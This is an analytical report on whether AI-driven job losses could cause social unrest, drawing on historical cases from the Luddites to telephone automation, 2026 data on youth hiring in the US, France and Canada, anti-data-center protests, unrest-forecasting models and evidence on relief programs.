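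These workers had tried legal methods first. In 1809 Parliament repealed a law that had stopped woollen manufacturers from hiring people without an apprenticeship. Mass petitions failed, including one that supposedly had more than 130,000 signatures. Then trade slumped and food prices rose sharply. A promise to restore piece rates calmed Nottingham for a while in 1811, but attacks there continued into March 1812 despite troops and a new death penalty for frame-breaking.

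Some of the most useful evidence comes from machines that were accepted more readily in some places than in others. Spinning jennies, which let one person spin several threads at once, provoked attacks around Blackburn and Bolton in 1768 and 1769. Resistance there soon faded because the growing cotton industry hired the people the jennies had displaced. In Somerset, protests kept jennies out of general use until the late 1780s. Machines for carding wool won acceptance in northern England, where they fitted into small family workshops. Workers resisted them for longer in the West Country, where specialists depended on carding for their whole livelihood. The technology was the same in each pair of places, so the difference must lie in what other work people could do.

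### Stagnant wages and the revolutions of 1848

Many British workers waited decades to benefit from industrialization. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. He named this period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. From 1840 to 1900, wages grew faster than output per worker.

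Economists dispute how much of this was due to machines. Nicholas Crafts argued in 2022 that labor's share of national income changed little, and that wages rose slowly mainly because productivity did. The pause is also a poor predictor of unrest, since it lasted sixty years while the riots came in short bursts separated by long quiet stretches. By the 1840s the main outlet for workers' anger was Chartism, a movement for the right to vote. It was sometimes violent, but its central tactic was petitioning, and its 1842 petition had more than three million signatures.

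In 1848 revolutions broke out in France, the German and Italian states and the Austrian Empire. During the unrest, carters tore up railway track near Wiesbaden and boatmen on the Rhine fired on steamboats. But historians also attribute the revolutions to demands for constitutions and national unity, and to the failed harvests and industrial slump of 1845 to 1847. In *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848* (2001), Helge Berger and Mark Spoerer compared more than twenty European countries and concluded that immediate economic misery and the fear of it were the main trigger.

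It is hard to put most of the blame for the revolutions of 1848 on machines, because Britain and Belgium were the most industrialized countries in Europe and neither had a revolution that year. Hunger does not explain everything either, because Ireland was starving and had only one small, failed rising.

### Machines that caused little trouble

In the early twentieth century, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for young American women. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced manual operators with mechanical switching in more than half of the US network. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) compared cities that switched at different times. According to the Cato Institute's summary of the research, *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, the number of young, white, American-born women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent after a city's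 first changeover. The lost jobs made up about 2 percent of all jobs held by this group. Because most operators stayed only briefly, Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that the change may have closed off entry-level jobs for as many as 10 to 15 percent of the women in the largest cohorts.

The automation of telephone switchboards did not lead to a wave of riots, even though operators could organize. In 1919 their strike had shut down telephone service across much of New England. Feigenbaum and Gross study jobs rather than protest, but their results suggest an explanation. Young women who came of age after the change were just as likely to have a job as those before them, because offices and restaurants were hiring. But women who were already operators were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paying work or out of work.

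Farming went through a much bigger change. According to the US Department of Agriculture, agriculture employed 41 percent of American workers in 1900, 16 percent in 1945 and about 2 percent in 2000. Tractors and harvesters were a major reason for the decline. It averaged about half a percentage point a year up to 1945, slow enough for much of it to happen as farmers retired and their children took other jobs. Many farmers also gained from tractors because they owned the ones that replaced their hired hands.

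In the early 1930s, farmers in Iowa blocked roads and disrupted foreclosure sales, but they were angry about debt and low prices, not tractors. In Arkansas, landlords were pushing sharecroppers off the land. The sharecroppers formed a union in 1934 and met violence when they went on strike. They were more like the English laborers of 1830 than the Iowa farmers, because they owned neither the land nor the machines and had few other jobs to go to in the Depression.

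### Rapid growth and slow institutions

Two theories from the 1960s try to explain why economic change can destabilize politics even when it makes a country richer. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that fast growth quickly changes who is rich and who is poor. The newly rich want political power to match their money, and the newly poor resent a loss that others do not share. Both have weaker ties to the village, class or family that once restrained them.

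Growth can make most people poorer. Suppose ten households each earn 100, and a new technology raises one household's income to 245 but lowers each of the others' to 95. Total income grows 10 percent, from 1,000 to 1,100, but nine of the ten households are poorer.

Samuel Huntington, a political scientist, put more weight on government. In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) he argued that disorder comes when new groups enter politics faster than institutions can develop to absorb their demands. He summarized the argument in three ratios:

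- Social mobilization ÷ economic development = social frustration
- Social frustration ÷ opportunities for mobility = political participation
- Political participation ÷ political institutionalization = political instability

These are ways to organize the argument and can't be calculated with real numbers. Social mobilization means that people move to cities, learn to read and come to expect more. Mobility means a chance to move up or elsewhere, and institutionalization means that parties, courts and other bodies are adaptable, complex, independent and coherent. The English laborers of 1830 fit the scheme fairly well, because they had little mobility, no vote, and no institution that had to respond to them.

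Later cross-country evidence suggests that hard times are more dangerous than booms, contrary to a simple reading of Olson. Alesina and colleagues found that coups become more likely when growth is low. Voth and Caprettini cite research finding that falling export prices made civil war more likely in sub-Saharan Africa, and a study finding that budget cuts typically led to social turmoil between 1919 and 2008.

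But most of these studies measure falls in total income, whereas Olson was writing about who gains and who loses. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas came closer to testing his idea in a 2013 study of Colombia's civil war. When the price of coffee fell, violence rose in coffee-growing areas, where many people depended on wages. When the price of oil rose, violence rose in oil-producing areas, where the income went to few people and armed groups could fight over it. The effect of more wealth on violence therefore depended on who received it. However, a civil war with established armed groups is very different from an ordinary labor dispute, so the result supports Olson's mechanism more than it supports any forecast for a peaceful country.

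Huntington's theory is harder to test, because an observer can always call institutions weak after they have failed. A fair test would have to rate them beforehand. The sociologist Charles Tilly objected on other grounds, arguing that discontent matters less than whether people can organize and how the state treats them. In 1972, he and David Snyder reported that measures of hardship did little to explain why collective violence in France rose and fell between 1830 and 1960. This seems to conflict with the evidence on food prices in 1848, but hardship may matter in extreme years even if it predicts little in ordinary ones.

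### Weimar Germany and late Tsarist Russia

So much else was going wrong in Germany in the early 1930s and Russia before 1917 that neither case can show what technology contributed to the collapse of their political systems. Both countries had industrialized quickly, and people who expect AI to bring down governments often mention them.

According to *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), German unemployment rose from just under 1.3 million in the summer of 1929 to more than 6 million in early 1932. This was far too fast for new machines to be the main cause, though German firms had introduced many labor-saving methods in the 1920s and some people at the time blamed these for the lack of jobs. World trade collapsed, foreign lenders withdrew their money, and a banking crisis followed in 1931. The government, which owed war reparations and feared another hyperinflation,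 cut spending and raised taxes, largely by emergency decree because it had no majority in parliament.

Support for the Nazis did not closely follow job losses. The party's share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37 percent in July 1932, but a 2008 study by Gary King and three colleagues found that unemployed people turned mainly to the Communists, while the Nazis gained most among people who had work but were poor, such as shopkeepers and small farmers. Fear of losing what they had may have mattered more than unemployment. Democracy survived the 1930s in the United States, which, unlike Germany, had not lost a war and had a constitution well over a century old.

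In Russia, state-led industrialization in the 1890s brought peasants into crowded factory districts. They had no legal unions and, until 1906, no national parliament. This is close to Huntington's picture of mobilization without institutions. But the 1905 revolution came during a losing war with Japan, and the 1917 revolution came during a far worse war with Germany, when bread ran short in the capital and its garrison mutinied. Historians still argue about whether the monarchy would have survived without the First World War. Leopold Haimson pointed to a surge of urban strikes between 1912 and the summer of 1914 as evidence that a crisis was coming anyway. Others think the state could have outlasted the strikes, as it had in 1905.

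Liu uses the two cases only as illustrations and warns that they do not establish a simple path from technological change to political breakdown. The cases better fit the weaker claim that a government already short of money, legitimacy and allies is less able to absorb a shock from any source.

### Which conditions recur

The best-supported condition for unrest is a lack of other work. It helps explain why unrest differed between remote parishes and those near manufacturing towns in 1830, between Somerset and Blackburn, and between English threshers and the young American women who found office jobs instead of switchboard jobs. Nearly every outbreak also came during or after a second hardship, such as a failed harvest or a trade slump, which often explains its timing.

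The evidence that political exclusion contributes to unrest is weaker. Luddites and farm laborers had no vote, and Parliament ignored or rejected their requests. But young telephone operators also had little political power, and they did not riot.

Unrest also depends less on how fast a technology arrives than on how fast jobs disappear compared with how fast people can find others. A telephone exchange could switch to dialing overnight, while the Swing Riots came 44 years after the invention of the threshing machine.

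This evidence comes from a biased sample. Historians study the Luddites and Captain Swing because they were dramatic, and someone who reads only about riots will find grievances and machines in every case. Caprettini and Voth avoid part of this problem, since 86 percent of the parishes in their data had no riot. But they still chose England's largest wave of unrest, so their results show which parishes were at risk in a riotous year, not how likely a new machine is to cause such a year. They call unrest over technological unemployment "a rare event". The evidence on cases without riots is also biased, because grumbling and threats seldom reach the archives.

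AI differs from these cases in ways that could make unrest more or less likely. Threshing machines did one job, and a laborer who could reach a town could find work that machines didn't yet do. Liu argues that robots running on general AI models could spread across many industries at once, because improvements to one model carry over to others, though most such robots are still in research or early use. If AI takes over office and factory work at the same time, displaced workers will have more trouble finding other jobs, which weakens the best-supported protection against unrest. But most rich countries now have unemployment insurance, legal unions and universal suffrage, which threshing laborers lacked.

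Anger over AI is also likely to have a different target. In 1830 the machine stood in a neighbor's barn, and its owner could promise to stop using it. The companies that control AI models may be far from the places where people lose work. A protest against a local employer may therefore achieve little, and people may direct their demands at governments instead.

As Dafoe noted, people may also react before they lose anything. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the expectation of advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict, just as a rumor of bankruptcy can cause a run on a sound bank. This argument is theoretical and has little direct evidence behind it. But something similar happened on a small scale at Wimbledon in 1791, when a farmer offered to thresh his neighbors' crops with a new machine. Local laborers threatened revenge before most of them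 had lost any work to it.

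## Detecting unrest before it spreads

A government can watch for the two conditions that recur most in past unrest, a lack of other work and a second hardship, but it also needs to know how far a grievance has developed. Many grievances never affect elections or public order, because people must first lose income after AI takes over their work, blame someone for the loss, and organize with others who have the same complaint.

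A warning system should measure each link in this chain separately:

| Link | Sign to measure | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Monthly hiring and employment by age and occupation | A recession can hit the same jobs |
| Lost income | Earnings of people who left or failed to enter exposed occupations; missed loan payments | Unemployment claims omit people who never had a job |
| Grievance | Repeated survey questions about whom people blame and whether they expect help | Many people worry about AI without being angry |
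| Organization | New groups, petitions, strike ballots, attendance at public meetings | Good organization can keep a protest peaceful |
| Votes, protest or violence | Election surveys by occupation; separate counts of marches, trespass, damage, threats and injuries | Arrests depend on the police as well as the protesters |

Anonymous payroll data, surveys and public records are enough to track all of these signs, so the system does not need police files on AI's critics. The early signs leave more time to act but are weaker evidence that trouble will follow. People can also skip the early stages. Those who fear losing their jobs may be angry before they lose them, and the neighbors of a planned data center may organize for reasons unrelated to work.

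### Young workers and AI in 2026

The most detailed evidence on displacement comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far a language model could take over or speed up their tasks.

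Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026, the number of 22- to 25-year-olds working in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 11 percent, while the number in the other three groups rose by about 10 percent. Young people's employment in exposed work was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed group still grew by about 4 percent, so there was no sign of job losses across the economy.

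This gap came from employers hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising in those where people mostly use it to assist their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible.

There is still a serious case that AI is not the cause. Before adjustments, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts this to 9 points, and also adjusting for interest rates and remote work cuts it to 8, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The data cannot show whether graduates are struggling for some other reason or because AI is replacing the kind of knowledge a degree provides.

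The timing also makes it harder to attribute the fall in employment to AI. Iscenko and Millet (2026) found that job advertisements in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT's release, and they attribute the later fall in employment to that earlier hiring freeze. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap was still widening in mid-2026, long after interest rates had peaked. A freeze that began in 2022 may well explain why the gap opened, but it does not easily explain why it kept widening for four years.

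Remote work is another possible cause of youth unemployment. Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?*, reports research suggesting that firms have less incentive to hire young people when staff work from home. In the ADP data, however, adjusting for remote work alone only reduces the gap from 18 points to 15.

France has a similar pattern. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues' *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 8, 2026) combined official hiring records with a survey of firms' AI use. Permanent hires of 21- to 29-year-olds had fallen by 28.3 percent since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap is smaller for older workers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop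 in exposed occupations at about 75,000 permanent hires a year.

Yet firms that used AI intensively had about the same total employment as other firms. One reason may be that fewer people left. In the same age group, the number of permanent contracts that ended fell by 23 percent in exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. Suppose a group of firms has 100 young employees and used to hire 30 and lose 30 each year. If hiring falls by 28 percent, to 21.6, and departures fall by 23 percent, to 23.1, the group loses only 1.5 young employees a year. Current employees would hardly notice, but there would be 8.4 fewer openings each year for everyone else.

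Statistics Canada's findings were more reassuring. *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (CityNews, 2026) reports that young Canadians may find it harder to get a job, but AI is not necessarily to blame. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, November 2026). Low AI use does not obviously explain why the study found so little evidence of an effect. *How AI is changing the workplace* (Liang, 2026) cites agency figures showing that 35.9 percent of Canadian workers had used generative AI at work in the year before March 2026, including 65.6 percent of those in professional, scientific and technical services.

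These results conflict less than the headlines suggest, because the researchers asked different questions. The American and French teams measured how much worse exposed occupations did than others. The Canadian headline is about why youth hiring fell at all. In France, hiring fell by 7.5 percent even in the least exposed occupations. If hiring in exposed occupations would have fallen by the same amount without AI, about a quarter of its decline had other causes.

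The samples differ too. ADP's records overrepresent large firms and exposed occupations in the American economy, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a smaller gap in national surveys. The French figures cover permanent contracts, which are costly for employers to end, so a French firm that needs fewer people has a strong reason to stop hiring before it dismisses anyone.

Other evidence suggests the effect is real. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found that hiring of exposed young workers fell in the United States and Britain. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, reports that employment in computer programming fell while the value of the industry's output rose in both France and the United States. Weak demand alone would not explain this, but a correction after overhiring during the pandemic could. A government should treat the hiring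 gap as a warning, even though it is unclear how much of it AI caused.

### Lost income and blame

The main effect in the 2026 data barely fits the usual meaning of displacement, because a graduate whom nobody hires has not lost a job. Someone who has never worked usually cannot claim unemployment insurance, so weekly claims could stay low even while a whole age group was unable to enter a profession. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found no matching fall in base pay, so wage statistics for employed people would miss the loss too.

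National unemployment rates are not much better. Canada's fell by 0.3 percentage points to 6.4 percent in November 2026, according to Statistics Canada's *Labour Force Survey, November 2026* (2026). In the ADP data, 22- to 25-year-olds make up less than a tenth of workers, so even a large shock to them barely changes the total. A more useful measure would be what each year's school leavers and graduates earn two or three years later, including those who earn nothing.

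What happens next may depend on whether young people who can't get jobs in occupations exposed to AI find decent work elsewhere, as young American women did after AT&T automated its switchboards. In the ADP data, growth in less exposed jobs made up for most of the loss. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds was 1.9 percent lower in June 2026 than in November 2022, while employment had grown in every older age group.

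It also matters where these people live. Brookings describes work by Manning and Aguirre (2026) on which places and groups are exposed to AI and which could adapt if jobs disappeared. A town with high exposure and few other employers is more like the remote parishes of 1830 than an equally exposed large city is. Employers' plans also give some warning. Genre and Parpais report on an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, in which two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

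Grievance is harder to measure than hiring. DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) reports that 62 percent of people in a 2025 French survey thought AI put jobs at risk. That is a high level of worry, but people can worry about jobs in general while feeling confident about their own. An analyst would want to know whether the figure is rising, whether people expect to lose their own income, and whether they think an employer, a technology company or the government has treated them unfairly. A sudden rise in blame among people whose earnings had also fallen would be much more alarming than the 62 percent figure alone.

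### How automation has affected voting

The best evidence that automation can change how people vote comes from research on industrial robots. In *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied voting in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They could not just compare people by current occupation, because a welder who was replaced by a robot and now works as a security guard would appear unexposed to automation.

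Anelli and his co-authors therefore estimated which occupations each person would probably have had before robots spread, based on factors such as age and education. They combined these estimates with how easily machines could do those jobs and how fast the person's country was adopting robots. People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers accounted for hostility to immigrants, traditional values and exposure to globalization. Comparing regions hid signs of economic distress and political dissatisfaction that were clear among individuals, because automation creates winners and losers in the same town. A warning system that relies on regional averages could miss these signs too.

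In *Political machinery* (2018), Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen compared American local labor markets and found that support for Donald Trump in the 2016 presidential election was higher in those more exposed to robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president, if exposure had not grown in the years just before the election.

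This claim is weaker than it sounds. Trump won the three states by fewer than 80,000 votes in total, so about three voters in a thousand switching sides would have reversed the result. With a margin that small, many other influences could also have been decisive. Places with many robots are also industrial places with their own political history. Frey and his colleagues tested other explanations, such as trade and offshoring, but no set of statistical controls can make Detroit comparable to a university town.

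The people who change how they vote may be those who still have jobs. Thomas Kurer's *The Declining Middle* (2020) followed workers in routine occupations in Germany, Switzerland and Britain, and linked support for right-wing populists mainly to those who kept their jobs while their social standing declined. Support for the Nazis had followed a similar pattern. A government that surveys only the unemployed would therefore miss employed people whose standing is falling.

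No study of this quality seems to exist yet on exposure to generative AI and voting. The technology has been in wide use for only about four years, which leaves few elections to examine. The robot results may not apply to it, because robots mostly threatened factory workers, while language models mostly threaten office workers, translators, programmers and recent graduates. These groups tend to have different political loyalties from factory workers, and their anger could benefit the left, a new party or nobody. Election surveys should start recording detailed occupations and AI use now, because researchers cannot reliably reconstruct them ten years later.

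Elections exist partly so that people with a grievance can change the government peacefully. A shift in votes is therefore not turbulence, and a new party that wins seats may be a sign that the system is working. The danger is greater when a grievance is widespread and no party takes it up.

### Protests and attacks in 2026

Much of the visible opposition to AI in 2026 has been local opposition to data centers. Residents typically object to the noise and to the electricity, water and land the centers use. Most of this activity is lawful and ordinary, such as attending planning meetings, signing petitions and voting out councillors. *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far* (Morales, 2026) counts the arrests of data-center opponents in the United States up to early August. Most of those arrested had acted peacefully and broken only "petty rules", as the headline puts it.

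Some of the conflict over data centers has become more threatening. In April, somebody fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who supported a data center, and left a note opposing such projects. By late September, local officials were receiving threats and police were arresting residents at public meetings, according to Gliha and Freeman's (2026) Scripps News report, *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

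The largest mass arrest came in the Netherlands in November. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent* reports that Amsterdam police arrested 150 to 200 people at a Microsoft construction site on suspicion of trespassing. The protesters objected to powering data centers with fossil-fuel generators. Police said they first seized break-in tools and let the group continue to a peaceful protest, but that some members then entered the site "with violence". They also alleged theft and damage. An arrest for trespass does not show that someone was violent, and a mass arrest can easily include people who only walked through an open gate.

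These numbers also show why arrests are a poor measure of unrest. One incident in the Netherlands led to four to five times as many arrests as seven months of protest across the United States. The difference owes at least as much to how the protesters organized and what the police decided to do as to how serious the unrest was.

In Montreal in September, about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at a building belonging to Mila, an AI research institute. Someone also vandalized an AI company's building nearby. The police had questioned one woman and released her. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) connects the attack with fear of an AI "doomsday", but one slogan, "burn the data centers", could as easily come from anger about energy or about technology companies. An analyst should therefore record the motive as unknown.

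Fear of extinction seems to have played a clearer part in an April 2026 attack on Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. A man threw a Molotov cocktail at his San Francisco home, but nobody was hurt. Police arrested a 20-year-old, who prosecutors said was carrying a document about the danger AI poses to humanity. Most people who have this fear campaign lawfully, and a single attacker reveals very little about them.

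Almost none of these events involved anger over lost jobs, so monitoring only employment would have missed nearly all of the unrest of 2026. Where that anger has led to collective action, the action has mostly been orderly. American screenwriters and actors, for example, went on strike in 2023 partly over AI and won contracts that limit its use. Complaints about work could become a larger part of the unrest if groups that formed to oppose data centers took them up. These groups already have members, money and contacts, which displaced workers usually have to build from nothing. An early sign would be unions and neighborhood groups signing the same petitions or sharing a platform.

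The lawful opposition may also matter more economically than the violence. Wilkins cites an estimate that social opposition threatened $130 billion of American data-center investment by mid-August. Some of these projects may do more harm to their neighbors than they are worth, so cancelling them would not be a loss to society. But developers cannot plan well when they cannot predict whether a permit will survive the next local election.

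### What forecasting models can do

Political scientists have been building warning models for decades, mostly for events much worse than unrest. The best known comes from the Political Instability Task Force, a research group funded by the CIA. *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), by Jack Goldstone and colleagues, covers civil wars, collapses of democratic government and mass killings between 1955 and 2003. The model distinguished countries heading for such a crisis from stable ones two years in advance, with more than 80 percent accuracy.

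The model needs only four facts about a country: its type of political regime, its infant mortality rate, whether several neighboring countries have armed conflicts, and whether the state discriminates against a minority. Regime type mattered most. Partial democracies with bitterly divided factions were at much higher risk than full democracies or full autocracies.

The model's simplicity is impressive, but it makes the model less useful for anticipating unrest caused by AI. If AI eliminated a tenth of a country's jobs next year, the four facts might not change, in which case the forecast would stay the same. The model cannot detect such a shock, though it is useful for ranking countries by how badly they might cope with one.

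ViEWS, a system run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is more responsive. Every month it publishes new forecasts for up to three years ahead, and for some regions it divides the map into squares about 55 kilometers wide. It predicts armed conflict and the number of deaths that will result. Recent violence is a strong predictor of more violence, so such systems are good at predicting that a war will continue but much worse at predicting a new one in a country that has been at peace. For a rich democracy without armed groups, the forecast will be close to zero even if people are angry about AI.

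The model best suited to ordinary unrest is the one Chris Redl and Sandile Hlatshwayo built at the IMF in *Forecasting Social Unrest* (2021). They gave a machine-learning program more than 340 indicators for 125 countries, and it correctly forecast unrest in the following year about two-thirds of the time. Existing unrest, food prices and the spread of mobile phones were among the most useful indicators. Food prices would also have helped forecast the revolutions of 1830 and 1848. But the program's training data covers 1996 to 2020, before generative AI was widely used, so it cannot have learned how a sudden loss of office jobs affects politics.

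### Why an accurate model raises so many false alarms

Even a good model will usually be wrong when it predicts a rare event. Suppose a model like Goldstone's covers 100 countries for ten years, or 1,000 country-years, and a serious political crisis begins in 20 of them. If the model is right 80 percent of the time for both crisis and calm years, it correctly predicts 16 of the 20 crises but also gives false alarms in 196 of the 980 calm years. Only 16 of its 212 alarms, or about 8 percent, are correct.

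The share depends heavily on how common the event is:

| Event and model | Chance per year | Correct alarms per 1,000 country-years | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political crisis, 80% accurate | 2% | 16 | 196 | 8% |
| Political crisis, 95% accurate | 2% | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| Political crisis in very stable countries, 80% accurate | 0.1% | 0.8 | 200 | 0.4% |
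| Major unrest, 80% accurate | 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |

Raising the accuracy of collapse forecasts from 80 to 95 percent would be a major scientific achievement, but nearly three-quarters of the alarms would still be false. In very stable countries, an alarm is almost meaningless. Major unrest is common enough for alarms to be right half the time, so forecasts of unrest will be more useful to governments than forecasts of collapse.

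An alarm that is usually false can still justify a response if the response costs little enough. In the first row, the chance of a crisis is 7.5 percent after an alarm and 0.5 percent without one. If a crisis costs 56 percent of a year's GDP, the earlier figure for regime crises with mass protest, then the expected loss after an alarm is 0.075 × 56 = 4.2 percent of GDP. A program that reduced the risk by a tenth would be worth about 0.4 percent of GDP after an alarm and about 0.03 percent without one. Spending 0.2 percent of GDP on it would therefore make sense only after an alarm.

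False alarms matter much more when the response itself does harm. A government that banned marches after every alarm would ban them in 196 calm years as well as 16 dangerous ones, and the bans might well cause some of the unrest they were meant to prevent.

Requiring a second signal would remove many false alarms. If another test with the same accuracy had to confirm each alarm, and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, 13 correct alarms and 39 false ones would remain. A quarter of the alarms would be right, but the system would miss 7 of the 20 crises instead of 4. But real signals are rarely so independent. A recession lowers hiring, cuts incomes and sours public opinion together, so three signals may reflect one ordinary downturn unrelated to AI.

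It is better for governments to match their response to the stage at which a warning sign appears on the path from weak hiring to unrest. A fall in the hiring of young people justifies collecting better data and surveying the most exposed places. If incomes then fall and blame rises among the same people, the government has a reason to send financial help and meet the groups that represent them. Credible threats against officials or executives justify protecting them immediately, whatever a national model predicts. Based on evidence from late 2026, hiring of young people has fallen in the United States and France, but there is little sign yet that this has led to unrest over jobs.

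## Supporting people who lose work

The most obvious way to prevent anger over lost income is to replace the income. Paying people who lose work may be fair regardless of its effect on public order, but a government that wants to avoid unrest also needs to know whether the payments reduce it. Much of the evidence comes from cases in which governments took money away.

### Budget cuts and unrest

*Austerity and anarchy* (Ponticelli and Voth, 2020) compares central government budgets with unrest in 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008. It measures unrest by counting the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions in each country, using the Banks archive. Countries averaged fewer than 1.4 incidents in years when spending rose. Mild cuts made no difference, but the average was 2.7 in years with cuts above 3 percent of GDP and about 4 in years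 with cuts of 5 percent or more. Most of the extra incidents were demonstrations, riots and general strikes. Tax rises had little effect.

A recession could explain this pattern, because it can both force a government to cut spending and lead people to protest. The relationship remained after Ponticelli and Voth adjusted for growth, but growth figures do not capture everything about a slump that makes people angry. Ponticelli and Voth therefore looked for cuts that a country's own economy had not caused. They reasoned that governments partly copy their neighbors. If nearby countries cut spending by 1 percent of GDP one year, a country typically cuts its own by about 0.5 percent the next. The part of a country's cuts predicted by its neighbors' earlier cuts should have little to do with its own current troubles. Because protest can spread across borders, the researchers excluded neighbors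 that had unrest, and they also adjusted for the neighbors' economic growth.

By this method, a cut of 2.5 percent of GDP led to 1.7 more incidents per 10 million people, compared with 0.16 in the plain correlation. Ponticelli and Voth think the plain figure is too low because politicians avoid cuts when they expect trouble. That may explain part of the gap, but a tenfold difference is suspicious. A banking crisis that hit the neighbors one year and the country itself the next could produce the same result. The neighbors' decisions also predict a country's cuts only just well enough for the method to be reliable. It is reasonable to believe that large cuts cause unrest, but not to rely on the figure of 1.7.

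The evidence on which countries are at risk is weaker still. The published version of *Austerity and Anarchy* found that cuts led to unrest only in full democracies, perhaps because other governments banned protests or newspapers did not report them. But the data include only 267 country-years from less democratic regimes, too few to rule out an effect of the same size there. Ponticelli and Voth's earlier draft, which used somewhat different data and methods, found broadly similar responses in autocracies and democracies, and no significant effect in the most mature democracies.

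In the draft, Ponticelli and Voth tested spending increases and cuts separately and found that increases did not significantly reduce unrest, so this research does not show that new spending would calm people. A cut takes away something people have planned around, and they know which government to blame. Italians protested in late 1994 against pension cuts planned for the next year's budget. By contrast, a new benefit for people who lose work to AI would make up for a loss that an employer caused, and they might still blame the employer. The data also cover all central government spending, including armies and roads, so we can learn little from them about relief in particular.

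The results suggest that a government should avoid creating a benefit it will later have to withdraw. Withdrawing it may not save money. In the draft, governments that faced unrest after cutting spending by more than 2 percent of GDP typically raised spending by more than 0.75 percent the next year.

### Direct tests of relief

From 1601 to 1834, every English parish had to tax property to support its poor, who had a legal right to help. By 1803 this relief cost 1.7 percent of GDP and equalled about 32 percent of the income of the poorest 30 percent of households. Some already saw it as compensation for people harmed by new technology. In 1797 the social investigator Sir Frederick Eden argued that relief could soften this harm without stopping the use of machines.

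*What Did the Old Poor Law Really Accomplish?* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) tested whether poor relief in England kept order. Greif and Iyigun measured the local taxes available for relief in 39 counties in each of six years between 1685 and 1815, and counted the food riots in the period after each of those years. A county with one standard deviation more relief per person had about 50 percent fewer food riots. Relief made a county less likely to have any riots, but did not reduce the number in counties that had them.

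The result is fragile. It loses statistical significance when Greif and Iyigun adjust for conditions common to all counties in each period, and becomes weakly significant again when they leave out the years after 1815. In those years, which include the Swing Riots, counties with more relief had more food riots. Greif and Iyigun link the change to population growth, which relief had begun to encourage. A simpler explanation is that the most distressed counties had to raise the most money for relief. Protests over land and enclosure were also more common where relief was higher, so relief may have eased hunger without settling disputes over land.

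*Social Organizations, Violence, and Modern Growth* (Greif and Iyigun, 2013) also links disorder to less innovation. If that is right, relief may have helped England industrialize, but the argument depends on the same fragile estimates.

A more recent test comes from India, where a 2005 law guaranteed rural households 100 days of public work a year at the minimum wage. Fetzer explains in a *Non-Technical Summary* of his research that poor monsoons used to reduce farm wages and increase insurgent violence. He compared this link in each district before and after the guarantee began, and found that bad rains no longer led to lower wages or more violence afterwards. When rainfall was 1 percent lower, participation in the scheme rose by about 0.46 percent, so people were using it as insurance. Wages also held steady for laborers who never joined.

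The Century Foundation's *Reducing Climate Shocks in India Through Social Insurance* reports from an early version of the study that conflict fell by 30 to 50 percent, starting two years after the scheme was introduced. SabrangIndia quotes Fetzer as saying that conflict fell by up to 50 percent in the districts most dependent on the monsoon. The government was also fighting the insurgents during these years, which could explain part of the fall. But a general decline in violence would not so easily explain why bad rains stopped leading to more conflict.

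Other studies of the scheme suggest that it reduced violence in some places but not others. Khanna and Zimmermann, in *Fighting Maoist violence with promises*, found that violence rose at first, mainly because police attacked insurgents more often. They suggest that civilians who trusted the state more gave it more information. Dasgupta, Gawande and Kapur, in *(When) Do Anti-Poverty Programs Reduce Violence?*, found that violence fell substantially in the long run, but almost entirely in districts whose local governments could already run such a program. A guarantee may therefore not reduce violence where officials cannot deliver it.

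The best-designed experiment found no calming effect. Niger's government chose at random which of nearly 4,000 villages would receive cash transfers over seven years. *Cash and Conflict* (Premand and Rohner, 2024) found that conflict events rose by 0.63 percentage points in the short term, largely because of attacks by foreign rebel groups. An earlier version (2023) suggests that groups such as Boko Haram wanted to sabotage a successful government program. Few rich countries have armed groups with such a motive, so the finding is a poor guide to what cash would do in France or Canada. It does show that applying the estimates from India everywhere would be dangerous.

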